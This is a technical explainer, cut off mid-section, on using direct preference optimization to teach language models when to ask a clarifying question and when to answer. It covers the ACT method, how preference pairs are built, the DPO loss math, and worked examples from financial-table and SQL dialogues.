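# Preference optimization for choosing between a clarifying question and an answer

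## The choice between asking and answering, and how preference training works

A language model that receives an ambiguous request can ask the user what they mean or choose one interpretation and answer. Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other, and in recent years researchers have used it to teach models to make this choice. Most of this work is on conversational question answering, where a user asks questions about a document, table or database over several turns.

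*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice between asking and answering with a table of "recorded investments". The table has one row for lease receivables, one for loan receivables, and a column for each of three regions. The Americas column lists $3,419 million for leases and $6,726 million for loans. A user asks, "What is the recorded investment for Americas?" The user might want the lease figure, the loan figure, both, or their average. The model can answer "$3,419", which is right only if the user meant leases, or ask "What kind of recorded investment are you asking about?" The example simplifies a dialogue from *PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022), a corpus of conversations about financial reports. In the original dialogue, the user wanted the average, so the right answer was $5,072.5 million.

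A third possible reply gives both figures and lets the user pick. Chen and colleagues call this overhedging and warn of information overload, though the harm is hard to see with only two numbers. In training, they allow only asking and answering. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instead train models to give several answers, listing each reading with its answer in a single structured reply, which saves the user a turn.

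A clarifying question asks the user for missing information instead of answering. A premature answer, such as "$3,419", is one given while the request still has several plausible readings. An ambiguity label records whether the user's request calls for a clarifying question or an answer, and an action label records whether a reply asks or answers. The two labels disagree whenever a model guesses at a request that called for a question. In PACIFIC, the ambiguity label is binary, and 2,462 of the 19,008 turns (13.0%) call for a question.

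Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give ambiguity itself a formal definition. Let $p_T^\star(y \mid x)$ be the true distribution of answers $y$ to a request $x$ in a task $T$, with answers that mean the same thing counted once. The correct answers form the set

$$\mathcal{W}_T(x) = \{\, y : p_T^\star(y \mid x) > 0 \,\},$$

and the request is ambiguous when this set has more than one member. On Chen and colleagues' list of readings, the question about the Americas has four. Tang and colleagues then define a smaller set, which contains only those correct answers that a particular model $p_T$ can produce:

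$$\mathcal{M}_T(x) = \{\, y \in \mathcal{W}_T(x) : p_T(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}.$$

One example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that doesn't know about the older film has only one answer to offer, so it gains little by asking which film the user means. Language models give every string some probability, so in practice the answers a model can offer are those with a non-negligible probability. These should closely match the answers the request allows when the prompt includes a table with the relevant figures, but the two sets can differ a great deal when the model has to answer from memory. Most existing work treats ambiguity as a property of the request alone.

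### Why ordinary training leaves the choice poorly learned

Language models seldom ask clarifying questions unless someone trains or prompts them to, even though Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that they can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it. Part of the reason is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example replies. For each token of the example (a word or a piece of one), SFT raises the probability of that token given everything before it. The first few tokens determine whether the reply asks or answers (for example, "What kind" or "$3,419"), but the loss gives them no more weight than the tokens that follow. The training set also doesn't include the reply that the model should have avoided. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found that assistant replies contained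 a question of any kind in only 11.83% of samples from UltraChat, a general dialogue dataset. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a filtered version of UltraChat and, across ten checkpoints, found no correlation between the amount of SFT and the model's agreement with humans on when to clarify. SFT works better when the examples come from the task itself. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, report that SFT on PACIFIC quickly improves the choice between asking and answering. The problem with SFT therefore seems to come largely from general-purpose data, which contain few questions to imitate.

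After SFT, developers usually train on preferences, and the rating procedure at this stage works against questions. Raters typically read a conversation and rank candidates for the next reply. Even in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators judged only the last assistant turn. Someone comparing "$3,419" with "What kind of recorded investment are you asking about?" can see that the first reply is complete, but not that the second would have led to 5,072.5. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this makes raters favour complete but presumptuous answers. Findings by Shaikh and colleagues are partly consistent with this explanation. In UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic preferences, questions occur in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones. As the team trained Mistral on these pairs, its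 agreement with humans on clarification fell (a correlation of −0.78 with training steps). Llama 7B models trained on preferences from real people showed a similar loss of agreement, averaged over clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. However, the test conversations were emotional-support chats in which the human helpers clarified in about 3% of their turns and Mistral in under 1%, both before and after preference training, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect is.

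### The DPO loss

The algorithm in the Mistral experiment was direct preference optimization (DPO), which is also the basis of the methods that teach models to ask. What differs is the pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That procedure first fits a reward model $r(x, y)$, a separate network that scores a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$. It then trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to earn a high score without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

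$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving that for the reward gives

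$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply and very expensive to estimate. DPO gets rid of it with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both replies belong to the same conversation, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the reward model goes with it. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the reward that the model in training implicitly assigns to a reply. The remaining loss is

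$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, including the table, $y_w$ ("winning") is the preferred reply, and $y_l$ ("losing") is the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole reply $y$, which is the product of the reply's token probabilities. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

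For the request about the Americas, let $y_w$ be the clarifying question and $y_l$ the guess "$3,419". Before the first update, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the guess, with $\beta = 0.1$ the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

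The gradient shows where such changes come from:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big].$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the first term in the inner brackets raises the probability of the question and the second lowers the probability of the guess. SFT only does the former. The factor in front, $\sigma(\cdot)$, weights each pair. It is close to 1 when the model's implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, and shrinks towards 0 as they rank it correctly by a wide margin. In the example, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.47 after the question's probability doubles and the guess's halves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make the model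 degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the clarifying question becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the guess falls by a larger factor.

### Policy, reference model and beta

The model being trained is called the policy. The loss measures its changes against a frozen copy called the reference model. Both normally start as the model produced by SFT. When that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by training on the preferred replies alone.

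$\beta$ decides how far the policy has to move before a pair stops mattering. For the expression $\sigma(\cdot)$ in the loss to reach 0.9, the odds of the question against the guess must grow by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$ over the reference model. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 81, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 3.5 billion. A small $\beta$ thus lets training go on pulling the replies apart long after a large one would have nearly stopped. (The second factor is less absurd than it looks, because a reply's probability is a product over all its tokens and small shifts multiply.)

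### Offline and on-policy data

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that someone collects the pairs before training and they stay fixed. Rafailov and colleagues sample both replies from the reference model, so the pairs resemble the policy's own writing at the start, but less so as the policy changes. On-policy data are replies sampled from the policy in its current state; *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts those from a recent checkpoint. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the range between offline and on-policy training with a single number $s$, the count of parameter updates between two refreshes of the model that does the sampling. At $s = 1$, every reply comes from the latest parameters. On-policy training takes more work, because a person or a model must judge each new reply while training runs.

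For asking and answering, the difference can be larger than usual, since a pair may contain a reply that the policy would hardly ever write. Chen and colleagues train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, but their initial rejected replies come from Gemini Ultra. Lowering the probability of Gemini's guesses may do little to change the guesses that Zephyr makes. Their comparison on PACIFIC, with 50 training conversations, is consistent with this. They score the choice of action by macro F1, out of 100, which weights asking and answering equally. SFT reached 69.0, offline DPO on the fixed pairs 74.8, and a version that samples replies from the policy 81.4. Their complete method, which also simulates the rest of the conversation, reached 82.2. On this measure, most of the improvement over offline DPO came with sampling. These results cover one corpus and a very small training set, and Chen and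 colleagues only tentatively attribute the improvement to the mismatch between the two models' writing.

### Two sources for the verdict

DPO needs a label for which reply in each pair is better. Methods that train a model to choose between asking and answering get this label in one of two ways.

One family of methods uses ambiguity labels to determine which response is preferred. If annotators marked the request about the Americas as needing clarification, the clarifying question is preferred to "$3,419", regardless of what the user would have said next. Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from pairs of this kind. The other family uses simulated outcomes. A language model plays the user and replies to the clarifying question, the policy or a companion model gives its final answer, and the initial response that leads to the right answer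 is preferred. Zhang and colleagues call the result a double-turn preference.

Labels and outcomes can favor different responses in the same pair. Suppose the request could come from four users, each with a different reading. The guess satisfies only the user who wanted the lease figure. The clarifying question can satisfy all four, provided that the model then reads the right cell or works out the average. A model that asks well but cannot do the arithmetic fails the fourth user, and one that mishandles every reply gains nothing by asking. Outcomes may therefore favor the guess where the label favors a question. In the label-based family, annotation mistakes pass straight into the pairs. The outcome-based family depends instead on how faithfully the simulated user behaves and how well the model answers once it has the missing information. ACT uses both the label, to determine whether the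 policy should have asked, and a simulated conversation, to determine whether a reply with the right action should be preferred.

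## Building pairs that set a question against an answer

ACT starts from a fixed set of pairs, which Chen and colleagues build before preference training begins. They build the pairs from dialogues that already contain a suitable reply at every assistant turn. Each of those turns yields one ask-versus-answer pair, so 250 PACIFIC conversations give 1,923 training examples.

### From a dialogue turn to a pair

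Four things describe a turn. The prompt $p$ holds the table, passage or database schema, together with the conversation so far. The reply $r$ is what the assistant said in the corpus, and $a$ is the action of that reply. The goal $g$ is the answer to the user's original question once any clarification is over. When the assistant answers straight away, $g$ and $r$ are the same. Chen and colleagues' Algorithm 1 then goes through the corpus turn by turn:

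1. Read the action $a$ of the corpus reply, either from human annotation or from a classifier.
2. Take the other action, $a'$, as the rejected one.
3. Keep the corpus reply as the preferred reply: $y_w = r$.
4. Have a strong language model $M$ write a reply to the same prompt with the opposite action: $y_l \sim P_M(\cdot \mid p, a')$.
5. Store the prompt, both replies, both actions and the goal.

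The DPO loss uses only the prompt and the two replies. The goal is not used to choose the winner, but ACT's second phase scores simulated conversations against it.

Chen and colleagues use Gemini Ultra as $M$. They give it ten example conversations, with a sentence of narration before each assistant turn to indicate whether the next reply is a clarifying question or a direct answer. In a similar prompt for one of their baselines, the narration reads "The user's last question was ambiguous. The Assistant asks a clarifying question." For the new turn, the narration specifies $a'$, regardless of which action the request calls for. After the request about the Americas, it specifies a direct answer, so Gemini has to choose one interpretation and answer on that basis.

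The format comes from *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which tested it with an older OpenAI model on emotional-support and persuasion dialogues. Crowdworkers judged that 88% of the prompted emotional-support replies and 89% of the prompted persuasion replies carried out the intended act, compared with 85% and 83% of the original replies in the two corpora. The sample was 100 replies per corpus, and the differences were not statistically significant. Still, Chen and colleagues cite this result as their reason for giving the job to a large model instead of crowdworkers or a smaller tuned model.

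Asking and answering are easier to tell apart than the eight support strategies in that experiment, so Gemini probably errs less often. But Algorithm 1 doesn't check the rejected reply. If Gemini asks a question when the narration calls for an answer, both replies in the pair are questions, and the model learns only to prefer one wording. Running an action classifier over the rejected replies would catch most of these cases, and ACT needs one later anyway.

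The preferred reply deserves more care than the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the preferred replies limits what DPO can achieve, while making the rejected replies worse helps little once the two differ clearly. The corpus question therefore has to be good, while Gemini's guess only has to be clearly worse. Chen and colleagues found that the clarifying questions in CoSQL, an existing corpus of conversations about databases, are often poor. One is "You should ask at least 3 questions", a leftover from the instructions to crowdworkers. Another asks which details the user wants before the user has requested anything. Algorithm 1 would use both as preferred replies.

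Instead, they built their own corpus, AmbigSQL, from Spider, which pairs database requests with queries in SQL, the standard database language. Gemini Ultra rewrote each clear request as an ambiguous one and wrote a question that would recover the missing detail.

### Why the pairs must run in both directions

AmbigSQL shows most plainly what the pairs should teach. Two of its requests concern the same database, and in both cases the user wants to know how many singers it lists:

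| Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about the singers." | A question about what the user wants to know | A query that guesses |
| "How many singers do we have?" | `SELECT count(*) FROM singer` | An unnecessary question |

The schema and the target query are identical in both pairs, so a model can get both right only by using the wording of the request.

If every pair preferred the question, the model could lower the loss by asking more often after any request, even a clear one. It could likewise lower the loss by never asking if every pair preferred the answer.

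A rough calculation shows how strong this pull is. Let a share $q$ of the pairs prefer the question, and suppose training can only shift the log-odds of the question against the answer by the same amount $b$ in every pair. The average loss is then

$$-q \log \sigma(\beta b) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\beta b),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\beta b) = q$. With $q = 0.5$, the best shift is zero and the loss stays at 0.693, so the model has to look at the request to make any progress. With $q = 0.13$, the share of PACIFIC turns that call for a question, and $\beta = 0.1$, the best shift is about −19 and the loss falls to 0.386. A model could thus remove over 40% of the loss without learning anything about ambiguity, simply by making questions less likely everywhere.

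In actual training, a model can learn this blanket shift and the real distinction at the same time, so the calculation exaggerates the problem. But fifty PACIFIC conversations should give only about 385 pairs, and a question would be the preferred response in only about 50 of them if the sample resembles the whole corpus.

AmbigSQL avoids the imbalance by design, with 7,000 ambiguous and 7,000 clear requests for training. PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA, a corpus of conversations about short passages, are both highly imbalanced, and because Algorithm 1 makes one pair per turn, the pairs are equally imbalanced. A developer could sample the rarer pairs more often or give them more weight in the loss. On PACIFIC, each rarer pair would need nearly seven times the weight, which risks overfitting to a few dozen questions. Balance also doesn't help if the winners are wrong. When Chen and colleagues chose the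 winning and losing actions at random, the model became worse at choosing between a question and an answer than it was after SFT alone.

### A premature answer about materialism

Chen and colleagues print one full pair from Abg-CoQA. The passage explains materialism, the view that matter is the fundamental substance of nature. It first contrasts materialism, as a single explanation of reality, with idealism, neutral monism and spiritualism. Later, it divides all philosophies into idealism and materialism. The user asks, "What would materialism be in contrast to".

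The preferred reply, taken from the corpus, asks whether the user means "singular explanations of the phenomenal reality" or the two categories. Gemini's rejected reply assumes the first reading and names idealism, neutral monism and spiritualism. The user wanted the contrast between the two categories, so the right answer was idealism alone.

Gemini's answer is true to the passage and would have satisfied a user who intended the other reading, but it's wrong for this user. The user's previous question was about "these two categories", and a careful reader might have correctly guessed "idealism" from that hint.

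If Gemini had made that guess, Algorithm 1 would still have rejected it. In Chen and colleagues' tests on AmbigSQL, Gemini Ultra's queries got the right result 31.2% of the time when given only the ambiguous request, and 77.0% of the time when the conversation included the clarification. The same model writes the rejected replies, so perhaps three in ten of the rejected guesses on ambiguous requests are what the user wanted.

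Penalising a lucky guess is defensible, since the next user may type the same words and want something else. But it means that a rejected answer in these pairs may be correct. The pairs train the model when to ask, but provide little information about which answers are right.

### What training does to one pair

A falling loss doesn't mean that the model has started to ask. Suppose, with invented figures, that the materialism question starts at a log-probability of −40 and the answer at −25. The question is the less likely string partly because it's more than twice as long. Let $\beta = 0.1$:

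| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question (preferred) | −40 | −34 | +6 |
| Answer (rejected) | −25 | −29 | −4 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | |

The gap between the two changes is $6 - (-4) = 10$. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1.0, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.0) = 0.313$, less than half its starting value. The odds have moved towards the question by a factor of about 22,000, but the answer is still $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely as the question, down from about 3.3 million times.

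In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) calculate how far the loss has to fall. (The first author is Angelica Chen, not Maximillian Chen, who leads the ACT work.) Let $c$ be the log-probability of the rejected reply minus that of the preferred reply, both under the reference model.

The preferred reply is at least as likely as the rejected one exactly when the loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Here $c = 15$, so the threshold is 0.201. When the loss reaches that threshold, the weight on the pair's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18.

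A small $\beta$ helps most when the question starts this far behind the answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight at the threshold would be only 0.0006, while with $\beta = 0.01$, the value that worked best for Chen and colleagues on PACIFIC, it would still be 0.46.

Angelica Chen's team also measured how often DPO corrects a wrong ranking, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The team used general preference data rather than clarifying questions, but DPO computes its loss the same way for any pair.

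Developers can monitor training on offline pairs with the reward margin, which is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two replies. Chen and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest margin on held-out pairs. But the margin measures movement away from the reference model, so it can rise while the model still favors answering. In the example, it rises from 0 to 1.0, and the answer remains much more likely than the question. To find out whether the model asks, developers have to sample replies and count the questions, separately for ambiguous and clear requests.

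### Two strings are not all questions and answers

The factor of 148 is not the odds that the model will answer instead of asking. The probability of asking is a sum over the set $Q(x)$ of all replies that ask:

$$P(\text{ask} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in Q(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The materialism question has thousands of possible wordings, each with a tiny probability. A log-probability of −29 corresponds to about $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$, so the model would almost never produce even the likelier of the two strings word for word. Nearly all the probability lies on replies that the pair doesn't contain. The model might therefore ask most of the time even while this question is much less likely than this answer, or rarely ask even after training has made this question the likelier of the two. The training works only if the change carries over from these strings to others with the same action.

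It can also carry over badly. Suppose instead that the question falls from −40 to −44 and the answer from −25 to −39. The gap between the changes is again 10, and the loss is again 0.313, but both replies have become less likely. The lost probability must move to other replies, and one of these might be a better-phrased question. In the example of the recorded investments, where the pair penalises "$3,419", it may move to "$6,726", another premature answer.

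Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and found it even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word replies. In one case, training a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

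According to their analysis, the risk grows with the similarity of the two replies inside the model. They measure it with the CHES score,

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each reply. Dropping the pairs with the highest scores largely prevented the damage to refusals. A question and an answer differ more than two refusals do, so ask-versus-answer pairs may be safer. "Yes" and "No" also differ, though, and training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" still cut its probability from 0.99 to 0.03. In that case the probability went to variants such as "yes", which did no harm. The score is cheap enough to compute before training, which seems wiser than relying on the difference in meaning.

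### Shortcuts

The two replies in a pair differ in more than whether they ask or answer, and the loss doesn't isolate that difference. The materialism question has 31 words and ends with a question mark. Gemini's answer is a complete, polished sentence of 14 words, whereas the corpus's own answers earlier in that conversation are fragments such as "nature of reality". Training could lower the loss on some pairs by making long replies, question marks, or fragments more likely.

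Long replies and replies with question marks are usually preferred in one direction and rejected in the other. On a clear turn in PACIFIC, the preferred reply is a short number and the rejected one is a longer question. In AmbigSQL the lengths are often reversed, because a query can run to several lines and a question rarely does. If the pairs are balanced between the two directions, a model gains nothing from a blanket preference for long replies. Balance can't rule out subtler shortcuts, such as writing at length whenever a request looks vague. A model could do that by giving a long answer that covers every reading, without asking a question.

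A question mark is a poor sign of a clarifying question. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) gives an example of a DPO pair in which a user asks whether a hotel has free Wi-Fi. Both replies say yes, and the preferred one adds an offer, "Would you like me to book a room for you?" Including such pairs in the training data would teach a model to end its replies with questions, but not when to ask a question instead of answering.

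The writer's style is harder to deal with because the preferred reply comes from the corpus and the rejected one from Gemini, whether the preferred reply is a question or an answer. A model could lower the loss on every pair by moving away from Gemini's style, whatever the request. The ten examples in the prompt should help by showing Gemini how the corpus replies look, but they won't remove every trace of its style. AmbigSQL has less of this problem because Gemini also wrote the preferred questions on the ambiguous half.

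*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) compares several ways of making pairs on general chat prompts. Two of its datasets contain the same replies, one from Gemma and one from Mistral for each prompt, and differ only in which reply is marked as the winner. A small Llama model started with a win rate of 14.2% on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Its win rate rose to 20.0% after training on the pairs where a reward model picked the winner, but fell to 10.3% after training on those where Gemma's reply always won. The trained models also picked up differences in style between Gemma and Mistral, such as the use of emojis.

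This isn't a clean test of the style shortcut. The reward model preferred Mistral's reply in roughly 30% of cases, so the fixed rule also introduced many doubtful winners, which Algorithm 1 doesn't do in the same way. One of Chen and colleagues' baselines, which is closer to the task, always prefers a stronger model's reply to a weaker model's, regardless of whether the replies ask or answer. With 250 PACIFIC conversations, macro F1 was 65.6 when Gemini Pro always beat Gemini Flash and 82.8 when Claude Sonnet always beat Claude Haiku, compared with 86.9 for SFT. On AmbigSQL, such pairs did about as well as SFT. The risk of fixing the winner thus varies a good deal with the models and the task.

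Several checks are possible before and after training:

- **Hide the conversation.** Train a simple classifier to pick the winner from the two replies alone. On balanced pairs, accuracy well above 50% suggests that something in the writing gives the winner away. On pairs with PACIFIC's imbalance, always picking the answer would already score 87%.
- **Hold the action constant.** Take two equally sensible questions, one from the corpus and one from Gemini, and compare their implicit rewards after training. A large gap in favour of the corpus question means that the model has learned who wrote it.
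- **Compare replies before and after training.** Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between paired replies, first in the training data and then between the trained and untrained models. The two distributions were similar, so a list of differences in the pairs gives fair warning of what the model will learn.

Huang and Goyal also propose a score for choosing pairs, which divides the reward margin by a measure of how much the replies differ in wording and in probability under the reference model. The score correlates moderately (0.59) with the improvement on AlpacaEval. It suits ask-versus-answer pairs less well, because a question and an answer will always differ in wording. The difference in probability is still useful for finding pairs that will be hard for DPO to reverse, because it is the same quantity as $c$ (15 in the worked example).

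The most direct way to fix the style shortcut is to have one model write both replies, which the narrated prompt makes easy. In Huang and Goyal's comparison, pairs from a single writer generally gave the best results. However, the preferred question then no longer comes from a person who knew what the user wanted, and quality matters more in the preferred reply than in the rejected one.

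## Training on the model's own simulated dialogues

In ACT's second phase, the model being trained generates part of its own training data. For each fixed pair in a batch, the model writes a new reply to the same prompt. If that reply asks a question and the corpus also has one at that point, another language model plays the user until the model being trained gives an answer. The new reply or dialogue then replaces one side of the pair, and an ordinary DPO update follows.

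Sampling from the policy addresses the mismatch between Gemini's writing and the policy's own, since Chen and colleagues expect the policy to give a fairly high probability to text it has just written. They simulate the rest of the dialogue because two single replies aren't enough to tell whether a question was useful.

### Algorithm 2 step by step

Each stored pair comes with its prompt $p$, the action $a$ of the corpus reply and the goal $g$. Algorithm 2 also needs an action classifier $A$, a user simulator $U$, and a success test $H$ with a threshold $\varepsilon$. It handles each turn in a batch as follows:

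1. **Sample.** The policy writes a reply $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$ with its current parameters.
2. **Classify.** $A$ decides whether $y$ asks or answers.
3. **Compare.** If that action differs from $a$, then $y$ becomes the rejected reply, and the algorithm skips to the update.
4. **Simulate.** If the actions match, $y$ opens a trajectory. As long as the policy's latest reply is a question, $U$ writes the user's response and the policy replies again.
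5. **Score.** $H$ compares the final answer with $g$. If the score is above $\varepsilon$, the trajectory becomes the preferred side of the pair. Otherwise, it becomes the rejected side.
6. **Update.** The DPO loss on the revised pairs changes the policy's parameters, and the next batch uses the new ones.

The other side of the pair is the same as in the fixed data. Step 3 uses the action of the corpus reply as the ambiguity label, so if the person in the corpus asked a clarifying question, the policy should ask one too.

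The published algorithm has two small gaps that a developer reimplementing it will have to fill. The loop in step 4 keeps testing the policy's first reply instead of its latest one, so a literal version would never stop once the policy had asked a question. Chen and colleagues clearly mean the latest reply. The pseudocode also sets no limit on the number of questions. A policy that keeps asking would fill the maximum sequence length of 1,280 tokens, so the developer needs to decide how to score a dialogue that never reaches an answer. Counting it as a failure seems the natural choice.

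### Three outcomes for the recorded investments

Chen and colleagues return to the request about the Americas with a user who wants the lease receivables, so the goal is $3,419. The corpus reply is "What kind of recorded investment are you asking about?" Suppose Gemini's rejected reply gave the loan figure, $6,726, as a guess.

In the **wrong action** case, the policy answers "$3,419" straight away. The classifier marks this as an answer, but the corpus reply was a question, so "$3,419" replaces Gemini's guess as the rejected reply. This happens even though "$3,419" is what this user wanted, because the algorithm compares actions first and doesn't check the outcome if they differ.

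When the policy takes the right action and the outcome is good, the whole dialogue becomes the preferred side. Here, the policy asks what kind of investment the user means, the simulated user replies "Lease receivables", and the policy answers "$3,419", which matches the goal. Gemini's "$6,726" remains the rejected side. Training thus discourages "$3,419" as a first reply and encourages it as a reply to "Lease receivables".

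In this case, the policy takes the right action but reaches a bad outcome. It asks the same question, gets the same response, then reads the wrong row and answers "$6,726". The whole dialogue becomes the rejected side, and the preferred side is still the question from the corpus.

| What the policy does | Preferred side | Rejected side |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "$3,419" at once | The corpus question | The policy's "$3,419" |
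| Asks, learns that the user means leases, answers "$3,419" | The whole simulated dialogue | Gemini's "$6,726" |
| Asks, learns that the user means leases, answers "$6,726" | The corpus question | The whole simulated dialogue |

After a bad outcome, both sides of the pair begin with a question, so the pair can only train the policy to ask better questions or make better use of the user's reply. It can't train the policy to decide whether to ask.

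Clear requests, which make up most of PACIFIC, go through the same steps. If the policy asks a question on one of these turns, the question becomes the rejected reply. If it answers, there is no user to simulate, and the success test applies to the answer directly. One PACIFIC user asks in which year a company's investments were higher, and the table gives 1,216.0 for 2019 and 1,212.9 for 2018. In evaluation, a model trained with ACT on 50 conversations answered with both years. In training, the same mistake would produce a pair of answers, with the correct one from the corpus preferred and the policy's wrong one rejected. Part of the second phase therefore trains the model to read tables.

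### What DPO does with a whole dialogue

A simulated dialogue with one clarification has three parts: the policy's question $q$, the user's reply $u$ and the final answer $v$. Its log-probability is the sum of three terms:

$$\log \pi(q,u,v \mid p) = \log \pi(q \mid p) + \log \pi(u \mid p,q) + \log \pi(v \mid p,q,u).$$

Let $\Delta_q$, $\Delta_u$ and $\Delta_v$ be the amounts by which these terms have changed between the reference model and the policy. Take the bad outcome above, and assume that the policy's question matches the corpus question word for word. Then $\Delta_q$ occurs on both sides of the pair and cancels, which leaves

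$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_u + \Delta_v)\big).$$

The question no longer appears in the loss. To lower the loss, training has to make either the wrong answer less probable after "Lease receivables" or the user's words themselves less probable, a problem discussed below. The pair doesn't contain the right answer, so the lost probability may go to 3,419 or to some other cell of the table. However, the fixed data also include the next turn of the corpus dialogue, where the prompt already contains the clarification and the preferred reply is the correct figure.

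When the policy words its question differently, the terms no longer cancel. DPO then lowers the probability of both the policy's question and the wrong answer, even if the question was good, because the loss treats the dialogue as a whole.

In an earlier version of the paper, which Chen and colleagues released in 2024, the prose made only the sampled reply the rejected side after a bad outcome, but the pseudocode used the whole trajectory. The conference version uses the whole trajectory in both places. This is the better choice, because otherwise training would penalize only the policy's question for a mistake in reading the table.

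Sometimes a dialogue fails because the model asked the wrong clarifying question. In a story from Abg-CoQA, a girl named Meghan whispers to her sister, "Lizzie, are you awake?" The user asks, "What did Meghan ask?" A model trained only with SFT responded, "Do you mean where did Lizzie see her father?" The simulated user said "No", and the model then said that Lizzie had met her father only once. The ACT model asked whether the user meant that morning or the night before, and then answered correctly. Both dialogues come from the evaluation, but if the policy had asked about Lizzie's father during training on a turn that called for a question, the entire dialogue would have become the rejected side of the preference pair. An action label alone couldn't have distinguished the two dialogues, because both models asked a question.

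The ablation by Chen and colleagues fits this account. Training on simulated dialogues hardly changed macro F1 but added about seven points to the post-clarification score, which measures only the answers that follow a clarifying question.

### The user's words in the loss

The policy writes only two of the three parts of the dialogue. The simulator writes the user's reply, which in deployment will come from a person. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they mask the user's tokens, that is, leave them out when summing the log-probabilities. Their formula treats a trajectory like any other reply, so read literally, it includes every token.

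If the user's tokens count toward the loss, a good outcome also trains the policy to write "Lease receivables" after its own question. It might then learn to continue the conversation by itself instead of stopping for the user. After a bad outcome, the policy can reduce the loss above through $\Delta_u$ alone, by making the user's reply less probable without making the wrong answer less probable. This doesn't improve the policy, because it never has to write the user's part.

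Masking the user's tokens removes the middle term and with it both problems. It also fits the idea behind DPO better. The user's behavior is part of the environment and doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so its probability should be the same whether the user is talking to the policy or the reference model. The log ratio of the two probabilities is then zero. A developer building on ACT should probably mask these tokens, whether or not the original implementation did.

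### The action classifier

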